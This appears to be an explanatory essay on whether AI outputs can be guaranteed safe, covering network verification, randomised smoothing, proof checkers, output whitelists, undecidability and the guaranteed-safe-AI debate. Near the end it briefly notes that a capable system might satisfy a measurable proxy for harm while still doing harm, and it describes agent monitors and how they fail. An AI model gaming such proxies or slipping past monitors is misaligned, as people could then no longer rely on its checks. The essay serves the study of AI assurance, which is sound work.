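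A safety record averaged across several cities does not necessarily hold in each one. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, the cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more.

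The figures also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In an earlier edition of the figures, Waymo compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, excluding freeways.

Crash figures don't count mistakes that do no harm, such as driving into a closed road without hitting anything. The cars also share software, so their mistakes are not independent in the way the rule of three assumes. If one car misreads a closure, the next car to arrive may well do the same.

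## Can outputs be guaranteed without knowing the training?

If a system passes every test, we can estimate an upper limit on how often it fails, but we can't rule out a failure on an untried input. Ruling that out takes a proof, but the proof doesn't have to refer to the training. It can be about the finished network, each output as it appears, or the set of outputs the system can give.

### Verifying a finished network

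*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes verification as proving that a network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. Programs called verifiers look for a counterexample. If a verifier can show that none exists, the property holds.

The best-known case is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 small networks from a prototype. Each takes in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of an approaching aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The paper proved, for example, that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The proof covers every combination of distances, angles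 and speeds within stated ranges. A check of another property found a situation in which a network's advice didn't match the lookup table it was meant to reproduce.

The verifier uses only the network's weights. If a network had learned from random web pages and ended up with those weights, the same proof would hold. So even a universal guarantee does not require knowledge of the training history, and the argument's third premise fails here as it did for failure rates. But the guarantee covers only the listed properties. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move.

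The simplest verification method carries ranges of values through the network. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer computes z = y₁ + y₂. Adding the two ranges gives −4 to 4, but z equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The wider range is narrow enough to prove that z never reaches 5, but not that z never reaches 3, although that is also true.

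Better methods track how y₁ and y₂ depend on the inputs. An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" when its ranges are too wide. A complete verifier keeps dividing the problem into smaller cases until it has an answer or runs out of time.

### Why verification is NP-complete

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which turn a negative number into zero and leave other numbers unchanged. If we know which of the two each unit does, the network reduces to a linear formula and is easy to check. But with 300 units, there can be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can usually skip almost all of them, but Katz and colleagues still needed more than four days of computing to prove one property for 41 of their networks, and ran out of time on the other four.

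They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by building logic puzzles out of networks. A puzzle called 3-SAT asks whether we can choose true or false for each of several variables so that a list of conditions all hold. One condition might be "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check it:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

This value is 0 if all three parts of the condition are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds the values for all n conditions, so the total reaches n only if every condition holds. (A few extra units force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. A proposed solution is quick to check, but the known general methods for finding one take exponentially long in the worst case.

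This result is about the networks of a given size that are hardest to verify. Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, so control over the training method helps even when nobody controls the data.

### What sizes can verifiers handle?

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks used in the competition vary greatly in size.

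| Network | Weights | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for questions to a medical chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The listed properties hold across ranges of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | No tiny change to the pixels alters the label |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | No small change to the chosen pixels, from one to all of them, alters the label |

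The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94 percent) in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That rate doesn't carry over to other problems, because the organisers limit the total time for each set and the participants vote on which sets to include. In a separate trial on 60,000 problems about image classifiers, the same tool failed to settle 2,994 within 1,000 seconds each. On one standard set of photographs, the best of these classifiers labelled 85 percent correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60 percent that the correct label would survive tiny changes to the image.

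Outside the competition, *Veriphi* (2026) applied verification to a network with 106 million weights that plans transport for Airbus. For 4 of 10 sample problems, it proved that the network's plan would still meet its constraints if figures such as delays and demand changed by up to 5 percent.

Chatbots are much harder to verify. Their networks have billions of weights, while the transformers in the competition are tiny because the team that supplied them deliberately used few layers. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only send inputs to a language model and read the replies may need about as many attempts as there are possible inputs. Examining the network's internals can reduce this work, but so far only for narrow properties. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a property of a circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the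 size of GPT-2. The researchers had built that circuit themselves, and it was not the mechanism the original model had learned. They also found that the property failed on an input their proof didn't cover.

The chatbot filter in the table also relies on a separate language model, which nobody has verified, to turn each sentence into numbers. The small network reads only 30 of these numbers, and the proof covers a box that contains the numbers for a collection of rewordings. The proof doesn't apply if a patient's wording of the question falls outside the box.

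### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes another method, which works for a network of any size but gives up some certainty. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs any image classifier on the copies, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to the labels this whole procedure returns, and the procedure is treated as a new, "smoothed" classifier.

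Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture within a distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, and for p = 0.1 it is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1,

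R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker within this distance could change one pixel by 0.64, or 100 pixels by 0.064 each.

The proof is based on the classifier that a given change to the picture would harm most. With two labels, moving the picture by a distance r can't reduce the probability of the leading label below Φ(1.28 − r/0.5), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z. At r = 0.64 this bound is Φ(0), or one half. At any shorter distance the probability stays above one half, so the leading label doesn't change.

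The theorem "assumes nothing about f", the original classifier, so it requires no information about the training. But nobody can calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate them by running the network on many noisy copies of the input, so the certificate holds with high confidence but not certainty. On ImageNet, one smoothed classifier labeled 67 percent of the test pictures correctly, and for 49 percent the label was correct and certified up to a distance of 0.5.

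Smoothing guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the original classifier labels 90 percent of the noisy copies of a frog picture as trucks, the smoothed one will label the picture a truck, with a certified radius of 0.64.

### Checking each output

It is often easier to check an answer than to prove that a system always gives good ones. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. Every line of a formal proof must be an axiom, a definition or the result of applying a permitted rule to earlier lines. A proof checker checks each line and rejects the proof if any line fails. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code, which others can then read.

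If an AI system releases only the proofs that a sound proof checker accepts, every released proof is valid, even if the system learned from uncontrolled web text or someone poisoned its training data. The system may still fail to find a proof, and no theorem establishes how often that will happen.

However, a checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. People still have to judge that, but they can do so by reading the statement, without following every step of the proof.

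The same approach works for software when somebody can state exactly what a program should do. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers from examples. An automated method analyzed the network and produced a Python program that did the same thing. Tegmark's team then translated the program into Dafny, a language for verified software, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. The guarantee applies to the program, which can replace the network.

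Not every skill can be turned into a program like this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares this to a physicist who could write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their own mother. Translating existing programs into safer languages is a more promising use, because the old program serves as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues report that researchers can already do this with proofs in some simple cases, but that the general problem still needs much work.

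AI now also writes verifiers. The makers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, call it "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code from their instructions in ordinary language. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Anyone can confirm a counterexample that a verifier reports by running the network on that input, but users have to trust the verifier when it reports that none exists, and several other tools gave wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope to eventually require verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

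Even a correct proof applies only to a mathematical description of the machine. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an output very close to a limit may fall on the wrong side of it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware.

### Limiting the possible outputs

When nobody can check whether an answer is right, designers may still be able to exclude the worst ones. For example, an AI that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit could be limited to a short list of creams that doctors have approved.

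Ordinary software can enforce such a list by passing on the AI's choice if it is on the list and referring the patient to a doctor otherwise, so the system cannot prescribe anything else. This guarantee is easy to prove, and it holds whatever the AI learned and whatever the patient types. The people who draw up the list can consider the dangers of every item in advance.

The list doesn't ensure that the AI chooses well. The AI might prescribe an acne cream for a rash that isn't acne, or one the patient is allergic to. Doctors would still have to catch such mistakes, for example by reviewing a sample of the prescriptions.

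A shorter list of allowed outputs gives a stronger guarantee but a less useful system. This tradeoff is manageable for acne but poor for a general chatbot. Limiting a chatbot to words in the dictionary excludes almost nothing harmful, because the harm comes from how the words are combined. Limiting it to a thousand approved answers would make it safe in a precise sense, but it could then answer only a narrow range of questions.

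A limit on each output also doesn't limit the outputs' combined effect. One tube of cream may be harmless even if prescribing a new tube every day would be harmful, so the software would have to count earlier prescriptions too.

Engineers can apply a similar idea to machines that move. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) put a conventional controller beneath one that learned from an expert's demonstrations. The lower controller corrects for disturbances and for errors in the model of the machine. Its guarantee comes from its design and requires no training samples. The guarantee for the whole system still depends on how the upper controller learned and on assumptions about the machine's dynamics, which the engineers must partly know.

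### What undecidability adds

Some people object that computer science has already shown safety guarantees to be impossible. They usually mean Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever recommend an excessive dose. For any program P that makes no recommendations, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, recommends an excessive dose. The new program recommends an excessive dose exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to determine which programs stop, which is impossible in general.

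The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, if the last line of a dose calculator caps the dose, someone can prove that its output never exceeds the cap. A frozen network is also much simpler than an arbitrary program. If its inputs and outputs have a maximum length, it performs a limited number of steps on a finite number of inputs, and in principle someone could run it on all of them. Running it on every twenty-word question could take 10⁸⁰ runs, so the obstacle is the amount of computation, which better verifiers can reduce.

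Open-ended agents bring the original difficulty back, because they can write programs, run them, store the results and continue indefinitely. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a program P and to delete the patient records if P ever stops. Predicting whether an obedient agent will delete the records requires determining whether P stops. A real computer has finite memory, so exhaustive checking could in principle answer the question, but there are far too many possible memory states to check.

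*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies a result of this kind to gatekeepers that decide what AI agents may run. One way to see why the result holds is to suppose that some finite set of rules could prove every safe program safe. We could then run any program on every input in turn while searching for a proof that it is safe. Eventually we would find a proof if the program were safe, or see it do something forbidden if it were not. We could therefore decide whether any program is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar limit by comparing the information in a case with what a proof system can describe, and more computing power does not remove that limit.

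A gatekeeper can still be safe if it refuses whatever it can't certify, though it will sometimes refuse harmless programs. A hospital can also deny its agent permission to delete records. If the permission system works, nobody has to predict what the agent will try to do.

### The debate on guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees from a system's outputs to their effects in the world. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components:

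- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

They explicitly set no requirements for how the AI was produced. A system that learned from uncontrolled web text could qualify, even if nobody understood how it worked, as long as the verifier could establish the required result.

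The world model is necessary because people mostly care about the effects of outputs. Anyone can check whether a recommended dose is below the maximum by reading the output, but whether the advice will harm the patient depends on the patient's body, their other medicines and what they do with the advice.

Somebody also has to write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even the rule that a chatbot should never give harmful advice is hard to formalise. People disagree about borderline cases of harm, and the consequences of advice depend on many facts. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers could choose something measurable that usually goes with harm, but a capable system might find outputs that satisfy the measure but still do harm. The proposal includes learning parts of the specification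 from data and using AI to help criticise drafts.

Critics doubt that anyone could vouch for the world model's accuracy. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and such data is very hard to obtain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, said that one group of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

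The dispute partly depends on how much the specification requires. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Ordinary software verification can prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a fixed list, but proving that it rejects every sequence that could harm people would require a theory of which sequences are harmful, which biologists don't have.

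Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about complexity in three ways. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a system provably meets its specification in the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the specification holds in reality over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

After 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but somebody has to justify the value of ε, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for human behaviour or the world economy.

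Their second answer is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an AI can carry out a harmful plan if it finds one course of action that works. A verifier has to rule out harm from every output the AI might give in order to guarantee safety, which can require a much better model.

Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can examine the assumptions, but it doesn't make them true. People may also trust a proof based on a bad model more than they should.

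The world model can also be learned from uncontrolled experience. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to be learned, because people can't write one for the economy, for example, by hand. A learned model of the economy extends patterns to new situations, like any other learned system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes world models that agents keep refining and people can analyse formally, and cites research in which the error of such a model can be measured. If the error is measured on a sample, the measurement gives a statistical guarantee, which a change in the world can invalidate.

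### Which tasks have a checkable specification?

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that formal methods require a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that if we had one we probably wouldn't need a neural network. The second point is often true of recognising objects in pictures, but not of tasks where a good answer is easy to check and hard to find. For example, mathematicians can say exactly what would count as a valid proof of a statement before anyone finds one.

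| Task | What somebody can specify and check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Every step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement captures the question |
| Sorting a list | The items are in order and none is missing or new | Nothing about the result itself |
| Translating a program | The new program does the same as the old one | Whether the old program did what its users wanted |
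| Advising an aircraft | The advice meets listed conditions across stated ranges | Whether following it prevents a collision |
| Prescribing for acne | The treatment is on an approved list | Whether it suits the patient |
| Giving medical advice | No dose exceeds the maximum | Whether the advice is good |
| Answering any question honestly | Very little, such as whether a quotation matches its source | Almost everything |

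For tasks near the bottom of the table, we can prove that the outputs have some useful properties, but these are only a small part of what we want. A chatbot that never recommends more than the maximum dose could still recommend the wrong medicine every time.

AI can help write specifications, but this creates a new source of error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that when language models translate ordinary instructions into formal ones, the result is usually grammatical but often has the wrong meaning. Suppose a hospital's rule is to recommend at most 4 grams of paracetamol a day, and the translation limits each dose to 4 grams. A verifier could correctly prove that the system obeys the formal rule even if the system tells a patient to take 16 grams a day in four doses.

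For agents, the survey identifies monitoring during use as the most mature approach and the only one that companies have demonstrably put into production. A monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, but it can usually guarantee only the next step or few steps. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. For example, a monitor might let an agent cancel a customer's flight and then block an improper payment for the replacement, leaving the customer with no flight.
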